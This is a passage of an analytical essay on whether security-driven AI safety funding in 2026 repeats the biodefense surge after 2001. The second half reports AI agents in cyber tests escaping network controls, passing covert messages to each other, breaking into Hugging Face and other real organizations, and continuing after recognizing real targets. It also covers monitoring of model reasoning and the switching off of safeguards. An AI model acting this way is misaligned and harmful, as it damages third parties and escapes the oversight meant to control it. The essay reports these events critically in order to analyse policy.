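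Estimates of the benefits have the same problem. If the stockpile deterred an anthrax attack, that year would look the same as one in which nobody was planning an attack. An attacker might also have switched to an agent for which there was no vaccine. COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed, could outweigh everything else in either the costs or the benefits. If research that NIH indirectly supported in Wuhan caused the pandemic, the losses would be many times larger than all the benefits of the countermeasures program, although it would still be debatable whether to blame the biodefense expansion for that grant.

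Even the danger of particular experiments is hard to estimate. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the same few experiments have served as the standard examples of worrying research since 2003, despite the surge in funding. Either most of the research was harmless, or the scientists reviewing it did not examine it closely. The paper also notes that oversight proposals described how to conduct reviews but not how to weigh future benefits against future harms.

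The benefits also need constant renewal, because vaccines expire. ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026) reports that the federal agencies working on countermeasures together received about $6.7 billion in FY2025 and estimate that they will need about $20.3 billion in FY2027. Agencies have a reason to estimate generously, and Congress may never provide that much. But any assessment that credits the expansion with a stockpile should also count the cost of keeping it usable.

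Philanthropic donors face a similar question, which has come up in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. One skeptic argued that the United States had spent $40 billion to $50 billion on anthrax research alone since 2001 and had mainly spread the danger around. That figure is almost certainly too high, since NIAID's biodefense research on all agents came to $17.2 billion from FY2001 to FY2014. Supporters of biosecurity giving did not defend the anthrax research. They replied that they did not fund that kind of work and that biosecurity is too varied to judge as a whole.

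Another participant estimated, by analogy with other fields, that the best biosecurity projects might be about 25 times as cost-effective as an average one, so evidence about the average would still be useful. A supporter replied that the typical past project had probably made people less safe. That is a personal judgment with no published calculation behind it, but if it is right, donors can't use the estimate, because multiplying a harmful average by 25 gives a larger harm. They would have to judge each project separately, starting with whether it puts more people in contact with dangerous pathogens.

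## Security money and institutions in AI safety

The critics' sixth premise is that security-driven AI safety funding would work the way the biodefense money did. Such funding is money for AI testing or safety research that governments justify mainly by threats to national security. Judging this premise starts with how much of this money exists. By November 2026 the publicly known amount was small, especially in the United States, where the government had mostly given its security agencies new authority rather than money.

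### Two renamed institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had more than 100 technical staff that year. Much of their work is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how far an AI system can help with, or carry out, tasks that could cause serious harm.

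The institute's work narrowed less than its new name might suggest. In July 2025 the institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. People worried about losing control of AI had been asking for such research for years, and in Britain it does not seem to have suffered from the security label.

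The American institute, also founded as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation, yet he gave the center a mandate largely about national security. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, tests models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

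The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader federal shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in AI, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. "Security" covers very different jobs, from protecting a model against theft, much like locking a freezer of pathogens, to finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, which is closer to the biodefense research that critics worry about.

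### A ten-million-dollar center

Congress let the American center spend up to $10 million in FY2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) and also directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British center.

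In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through FY2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million.

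The administration's FY2027 request would add $17 million for AI at NIST, part of it to expand the center, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). But it would also cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million.

Civilian biodefense spending was already $414 million in the year before the anthrax letters, about 40 times the center's present budget. Ari Schuler's estimate for FY2005 was 18 times the $414 million figure. An 18-fold increase would take the center to about $180 million a year, more than Obernolte's withdrawn amendment proposed.

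Much larger sums go to military use of AI. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a forum post that its author later updated, cites a Pentagon deal with the AI company xAI worth up to $200 million, which is 20 times the center's yearly budget. The deal was for AI services, not safety testing.

Intelligence agencies could also be funding AI safety in secret. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in FY2026, and the Pentagon reported another $31 billion for military intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Neither total lists AI separately. If a tenth of one percent of the combined sum went to testing AI, it would be about $109 million, more than the known budgets of the American center and the British institute together. Total intelligence spending rose in FY2026, but it had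 fallen the year before, and no published source links the increase to AI safety.

Some advocates already use biodefense to argue for funding the center. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that chatbots could soon lower the barriers to a biological attack and that specialized models could eventually help design new pathogens. It presents funding for NIST and the center as part of a "high-return, low-cost biodefense policy" and calls for the center to test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones. Officials made a very similar case after 2001. So far, the argument for the center has produced a budget about 1/150 the size of the new money NIAID received in FY2003.

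### The orders of June 2026

In 2026, alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached officials who had little to do with technology policy. Anton Leicht reports in his essay *Locked Down* that small banks' fears about cybersecurity drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several departments to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may let officials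 help choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit.

The rest of the order deals mostly with defending computer systems. Agencies were to harden their own networks, extend security tools to places such as rural hospitals and community banks, and create a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically asked for FY2027 funds to run it.

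The Congressional Research Service also noted that companies could decline to take part, and that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The testing process and the voluntary framework were due by August 1. Leicht writes that the administration refused to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check how the reviews work.

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Most of its instructions are about acquiring and using AI quickly. Military and intelligence agencies must buy the most advanced models from several vendors, share data and models, and plan for more computing power. The Energy Department must develop ways to apply AI to national security missions, and the director of national intelligence must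 put more effort into collecting and analyzing foreign AI.

A smaller part of the memorandum concerns safety as AI researchers would understand it. Trump told the NSA and other agencies to propose standard methods for testing AI, and asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses. Agencies may also run joint exercises with companies in which testers try to break or misuse a model. The memorandum makes research on reliable, steerable and controllable AI a priority. It uses "controllability" to mean being able to monitor and correct a system, which is also a central aim of work on preventing loss of control. But the test range and the best practices that agencies are to develop alongside this research depend on Congress appropriating money.

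Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. On balance, the memorandum's instructions support that reading.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it has no legal force. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

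Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks and how it could respond under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its charter covers biosafety, water, energy, finance, transportation, agriculture and emergency services, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The force may consider a law requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches and cases in which someone bypasses a model's safety restrictions.

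Clayton's group coordinates agencies and is not a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. No budget has been announced for it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who works with Obernolte on AI legislation, objected that the group does not replace laws and safeguards for the leading laboratories.

The civilian center that tests models did poorly in the same months. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former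 officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

Critics fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is possible, since the biodefense budget grew fastest when the White House was most interested. But the public has little way to tell whether the extra attention has improved a testing body's work if that body publishes nothing.

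Two changes in November involved no safety testing or new funds. The Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate enforcement and prevent misuse of AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office and left its programs unchanged. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described the office's mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it had under the old name, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

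| Body or measure | What it mainly covers | Publicly known money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and safeguards research | Roughly $80 million a year |
| US center at NIST | Testing | Up to $10 million in FY2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber testing, early access to models, network defense | Existing funds only |
| NSPM-11 | Military and intelligence use, with some testing and control research | Depends on appropriations |
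| White House Accord | Companies' own controls and audits | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and a report on risks | None announced |
| Pentagon Super Intelligence Office | Building military capability | Existing programs continue |

### Authority without a surge of money

Some parts of American AI policy in 2026 fit the Copenhagen School's idea of securitization well, because officials declared a grave threat and took measures outside normal politics, but the parts that involve money do not fit it well.

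Trump, Bessent and Clayton are the most obvious securitizing actors, but AI companies have also helped present AI as a security threat. Much of the evidence of danger came from the companies' own tests and warnings, and OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the federal center. The biodefense scientists of 2001 also had an interest in the threat they described, but they did not own the pathogens or sell access to them.

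Officials describe more than one threat. Executive Order 14409 focuses mainly on cyberattacks against the government and essential services. Clayton also sees a danger that another country might take the lead, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". These concerns can lead to conflicting policies, because fear of cyberattacks is a reason to hold a model back, while fear of China is a reason to build and use it sooner. Biodefense had a milder version of this conflict, since officials wanted countermeasures quickly but the work itself created risks.

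Informal restrictions look like the most exceptional measures. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access under Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program, and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. They also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took it off the market until the company persuaded them that its safeguards worked. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. No licensing law authorized these decisions. The audience that mattered was a handful of companies, and they complied. Congress played a much smaller part, and several influential Republican senators reportedly learned of the Super Intelligence Force only when Trump announced it.

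After the anthrax letters, Congress provided $2.9 billion within about three months. By November 2026, the alarm over Mythos had led to new powers for the NSA, pressure on companies and a series of new offices, but no comparable appropriation. The AI response therefore looks more like the select agent rules of 2001 and 2002 than the money that built the laboratories. In Kelle and Dando's terms, officials treated AI-enabled cyberattacks as an urgent threat but did not fund the civilian testers accordingly.

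The money may still come, as the big increase in biodefense research funding did a year after the anthrax letters. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February 2027, when presidents are supposed to submit their budgets. If the report describes AI as a grave threat, officials could ask for large sums before anyone has settled how much testing the country needs, as happened with high-containment laboratories.

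### Leicht's case for accepting some securitization

Leicht thinks the securitization of AI will continue and is partly justified. He argues that states disarm private groups whose power rivals their own and have usually absorbed powerful military technology. AI systems can now threaten critical infrastructure. He thinks the danger will grow as companies apply the same methods to biology, and spread as weaker developers catch up and release models that anyone can download and modify.

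Private companies can offer only partial reassurance, such as that a safeguard will probably hold or that stealing a model would take time. Leicht expects intelligence officials and frightened politicians to find this unsatisfying. Governments failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, but he thinks AI is easier to control because it relies on expensive, centralized computing and because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill. A government could also use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's AI.

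In his account, control increases in small steps, as officials overreach, retreat after protests, and keep some of what they gained. The most important effect of Executive Order 14409 is that the NSA sees a model early and then has weeks when it could intervene or delay its evaluation. Once the relevant information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they are competent to judge, and outsiders can't check.

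Leicht objects more to the concentration of power than to the restrictions. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a basic law soon, and whistleblowers to have protection. He also wants an incident investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but does not regulate. Above all, he wants independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing, so that the government has less reason to move that work into secret agencies.

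Leicht's argument is persuasive about incentives but hard to disprove. If officials tighten control, that confirms the trend, and if they back down, he can say that some of that control will remain. Officials did back down in some cases, since Fable 5 came back and opponents of an earlier draft of the order won a shorter review period. But later events mostly supported his argument. Trump put the intelligence chief in charge of AI policy two months after the framework was due. The civilian center, whose recovery from near-abolition Leicht had cited as a hopeful sign, had no permanent head by November and was publishing nothing.

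His remedy would also address a weakness of biodefense, where outside analysts had to compile the budget themselves and for years nobody evaluated the safeguards against insiders. Independent testers with legal access would give the public some of the information it lacked then. But they would not necessarily reduce the number of people working with dangerous capabilities, and might increase it.

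### The argument that security weakens safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk lets AI companies and safety organizations decide how much danger the public must accept. They believe this has lowered the standards for military AI.

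They start with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr suggested that the risk of death from nuclear power should be at most about one in 10,000 per person per year, and that designers should aim for about one in 100 million. He held that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide whether it is acceptable.

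Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have taken over both roles. They also accuse the field of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and weakening their definitions. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets an agreed standard. Without that standard, a company can produce the document without settling how safe the system must be. If the military then relies on such assurances, it may adopt unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit, which would harm national security.

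The strongest part of this argument, that thresholds are missing, also applies to biodefense. GAO asked for a similar judgment when it called for one body to weigh the combined risk of high-containment laboratories. NSPM-11 requires testing and requires that agencies' AI be reliable and controllable, but it sets no numerical level of acceptable failure. The civil-liberties group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to rights and privacy law, though EPIC is less concerned with engineering standards.

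Other parts of the paper are now out of date. Khlaaf and West treated many claims about AI's abilities as hype, a view that is harder to defend about cyberattacks after 2026. They also blamed technologists for setting thresholds, but the NSA's director now sets an important one. The director is a public servant but relies on classified tests, so this is hardly the democratic deliberation they wanted. They give good reasons to expect weaker standards, but no measured case in which security rhetoric caused a system to pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

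The forum post on military deals comes closer to the biodefense critics' fear, predicting that governments will keep secret models trained for harmful tasks, such as cyberattacks, and improve them with published alignment research. Methods for making a model follow its developer's wishes work whatever those wishes are, so progress in safety would also help people who want a dangerous model to obey them. The post concedes that outsiders could not confirm the prediction without leaks. NSPM-11 makes it somewhat more plausible, because Trump asked for research on steerability "in fulfillment of mission requirements", and some of those missions are offensive.

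## How testing for dangerous AI capability can add to it

Government AI safety work could add to the danger through ordinary testing, even without any secret hacking models. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try, much as Project Jefferson's researchers needed the resistant anthrax strain to learn whether the vaccine would stop it. In 2026 several such tests led to break-ins at real organizations.

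### Drawing out a harmful ability

Many cyber evaluations work like the security contest called capture the flag. Testers hide a piece of information on a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic argues in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it has to understand what a model can do before it can design suitable safeguards.

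Running a test does not change the model, so any ability it reveals was already there, but testers sometimes prepare a more dangerous version first. Anthropic occasionally tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safety training its other models receive. These versions are probably the closest AI equivalent to Project Jefferson's strain.

Testers have done the same in biology. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes two small studies in which volunteers played attackers planning to use a pathogen. One study gave them a model with its safeguards removed. Neither found that the volunteers planned significantly better with a chatbot than with a search engine. Pannu and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from these results, and the models have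 improved a great deal since.

A test can also add capability by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages and pool their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this made them much more capable than any one agent alone.

Testers reply that it is better to discover a dangerous ability in the laboratory than after release. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. That is a good reason to test a model that customers are about to use. It is a weaker reason to test the research model behind most of the July incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it, although the company still needed to know whether it was safe to run internally.

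### Switching the safeguards off

AI companies add protections to public models, such as classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers often turn these protections off. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account of the July incident that it ran the test without its usual classifiers to estimate the model's maximum cyber ability.

The protections make a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. Anthropic believes its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did in its own incidents.

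Testers still have a sound reason to remove safeguards, because a safeguard can hide an ability without eliminating it. SecureBio found that some newer models scored lower on its biology tests than older ones from the same company because the newer models refused risky questions. A government that relied on those scores might wrongly conclude that the newer models were less capable in biology.

This is a reason to turn off filters that block a model's answers, but not to run a test unmonitored, because monitoring would not lower the model's score. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into another company.

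### Giving defenders access

Companies have also let selected outsiders use powerful models for defense. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave some companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos. According to SecureBio, this gave them time to find and strengthen exposed systems before others could exploit them. OpenAI runs a trusted access program for cyber defenders and added Hugging Face to it after the July attack. In September, OpenAI also announced that it would use a program called Daybreak to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and loosen some of the model's cyber safeguards.

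As with pathogens, giving more people access raises the risk of misuse unless the companies screen and supervise them well. Nobody seems to publish a count of these people comparable to the Federal Select Agent Program's.

Defenders reply that attackers will eventually have similar tools and that companies can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. The 2026 incidents don't contradict this, because the known cases began in tests or training runs, not with a customer who had special access.

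SecureBio calls Anthropic's early access an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Access now also depends on informal government decisions, such as the block on Glasswing's expansion that Leicht describes. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, it reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company responded by shutting the model off worldwide. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Approving people to work with pathogens is slow, but it produces a list of who has access.

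### Test material that others can reuse

Capture-the-flag exercises are useful for training as well as testing because their answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for reaching a goal and let it work out how to get there. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, suspects that OpenAI's agents misbehaved while learning cybersecurity tasks this way, though he says he knows little about how such training works in practice (Willison 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

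OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the July model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its cyber tests. So training tasks can add a dangerous tendency as well as a skill, even when developers did not design them to teach hacking.

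Publishing a test can also affect its results. After reaching the internet, some of OpenAI's agents found the paper and code for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. The code made the answers easy to work out, but the agents kept attacking because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would check how they had found the answers. Hugging Face later posted a note on its website telling AI agents that a related test was already free to download and that there was "no need to hack us".

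In biology, the reusable material is often data. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that built a model of genomes and left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the model on a set of these viruses. Leaving hazardous data out of an open model offered little protection because anyone who had the data could add it back. Pannu and colleagues also warn that laboratories could cause accidents if they worked with live pathogens to generate large amounts of data on what makes pathogens harmful. AI research would then add to the work in high-containment laboratories.

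People who build tests have a good reason to share them. SecureBio wants standard tests so that scores are comparable across models and testers. Testers could publish only the scores, but then outsiders could not check whether the tests measured anything useful. A sensible compromise might be to publish easier tasks and restrict the most hazardous ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test.

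In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs like these. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a server that supplied them with software. The staff who dealt with the outage did not know how significant the messages were. They closed one security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

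The main attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity on July 19. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

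The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied private test material into a public dataset and used or viewed four accounts on other companies' services. They took administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The design of the test made this more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent but gave them no good way to stop when a task seemed impossible.

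OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. When models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, OpenAI now requires that their reasoning be monitored. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

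According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the period from July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but excludes the missed warnings in May and most of the delay before OpenAI noticed, when much of the oversight failure occurred.

### One contractor, four companies

On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations, and one model continued after recognizing that its target was real.

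All six runs took place in or around test environments built by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the tests as they ran.

The most serious intrusion exposed passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real records. In another case, malware from the test was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, which lost credentials. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

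Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and promised to monitor more closely and check contractors more strictly. It also temporarily halted some training and reorganized staff, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

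Other customers of Irregular then disclosed incidents too. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website, which it mistook for part of an exercise. Irregular had invented a company name for the exercise without noticing that it matched a real domain. The next day Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta gave few details but promised a full account.

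Google took much longer to disclose its case. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May and, by Google's account, stopped each time it recognized that the target was real. Irregular told Google about this in late July, but Google confirmed it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because Gemini had caused no damage, though it made sure the three companies knew. By contrast, a laboratory that releases a select agent has to tell the government even if nobody falls ill.

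The Irish Times and Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* also link Irregular to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI treats the two as separate and says the Hugging Face test ran on OpenAI's own systems. The distinction matters because Irregular left a route to the internet open, while OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier.

Irregular's explanation is incomplete. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and describes all the later disclosures as the same underlying problem, but Anthropic reported three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been. Adding up the companies' figures might count some victims twice, because several models attacked the domain with the matching name.

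Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release, often within 48 to 72 hours. It estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. It also explains that ordinary security software helps little because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious. These are real difficulties, but checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

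The contractor defends internet access in some tests on the grounds that real attackers use the internet and a test without it can underestimate the danger. That may be true in general, but it is a poor defense of these cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI had told the models they had no access.

Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reported. It also plans to increase human review of what the models do and to check invented company names before each run.

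The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls Irregular a single point of failure. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that few organizations can do this kind of testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular in August. Elisa Harris wanted to make biodefense safer by concentrating the work in fewer laboratories, but in AI testing, concentration meant that one contractor's mistakes affected four of the largest developers.

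### A government test on the open internet

The British case involved no contractor. Between July 25 and July 28, AI agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind, and most of the actions came from one long chain of activity.

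AISI found no real-world harm, but this was partly luck. A human reviewer rejected the harmful code, and a member of the public who tested it had isolated it as a precaution. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools and work as a human attacker would, so nothing had escaped. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, as a trusted testing partner may do. But it had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and mistakes in some instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Bad instructions explain only part of what happened, because in other runs agents went beyond instructions that were correct.

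AISI made a more serious mistake in having no system for watching the test while it ran. Its general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until July 28, and staff then stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that it once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. It told OpenAI about the incident on August 3, six days after finding it.

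AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test and check that tasks can be solved as intended. AISI also plans an independent review by METR and is searching its past tests for similar behavior.

### Incidents during training

Other cases came from training. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked the software package distributor RubyGems in May and that agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then found unauthorized edits, failed attempts to exploit one of its tools and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. The department did not process them.

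On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over unsafe testing. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, some of which exposed the personal data of other organizations' employees. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that affects every large developer. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

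The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most must be much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, or many more victims would probably have come forward. As with laboratory accidents, reports have risen partly because people have started looking.

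### Insiders at AI companies

The incidents show some of the groups that can use models without their safeguards. Some OpenAI researchers could evidently use the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, since the company later restricted their access. AISI staff could use the most capable models until the institute disabled internal access. Irregular, which has about 45 employees and roughly $80 million from venture investors, could run several developers' models without the usual protections. The developers have not published how many people have such access or how they screen them.

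A company can log what a tester does with a model and withdraw access. But someone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it indefinitely and train away its refusals. The theft might also be hard to notice because the original stays in place, and pathogen inventories have a similar weakness.

There has been at least one confirmed insider theft at an AI developer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and data centers the company uses for AI. The case shows that an employee can get valuable files out of a leading developer, but it is little evidence of how well developers protect their model weights, because the stolen secrets did not include a dangerous model.

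Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights or an insider's help. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* describes an attempt to learn how Gemini reasons by sending it more than 100,000 prompts. Google calls this theft of intellectual property.

Irregular points out that companies now also have to guard against their own models. Organizations usually watch for employees who behave unusually, but a model in a hacking test behaves unusually all the time. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster without recruiting or deceiving any employee, so personnel screening would not have helped.

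As part of its response, OpenAI will let the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce study its internal models, training data, source code and monitoring systems in a pilot program, Inc. Russia reports. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding their behavior. OpenAI decides in advance which models and training periods Apollo may examine, and can withhold material for security reasons. The program adds people who could leak or misuse a model, but they could also notice what OpenAI's staff missed in May. The benefit probably outweighs the risk as long as the group stays small and the reviewers do not receive copies of the weights.

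### Who paid, and what caused the accidents

Companies funded most of the tests that went wrong. These include Irregular's tests, because Irregular calls the developers its customers.

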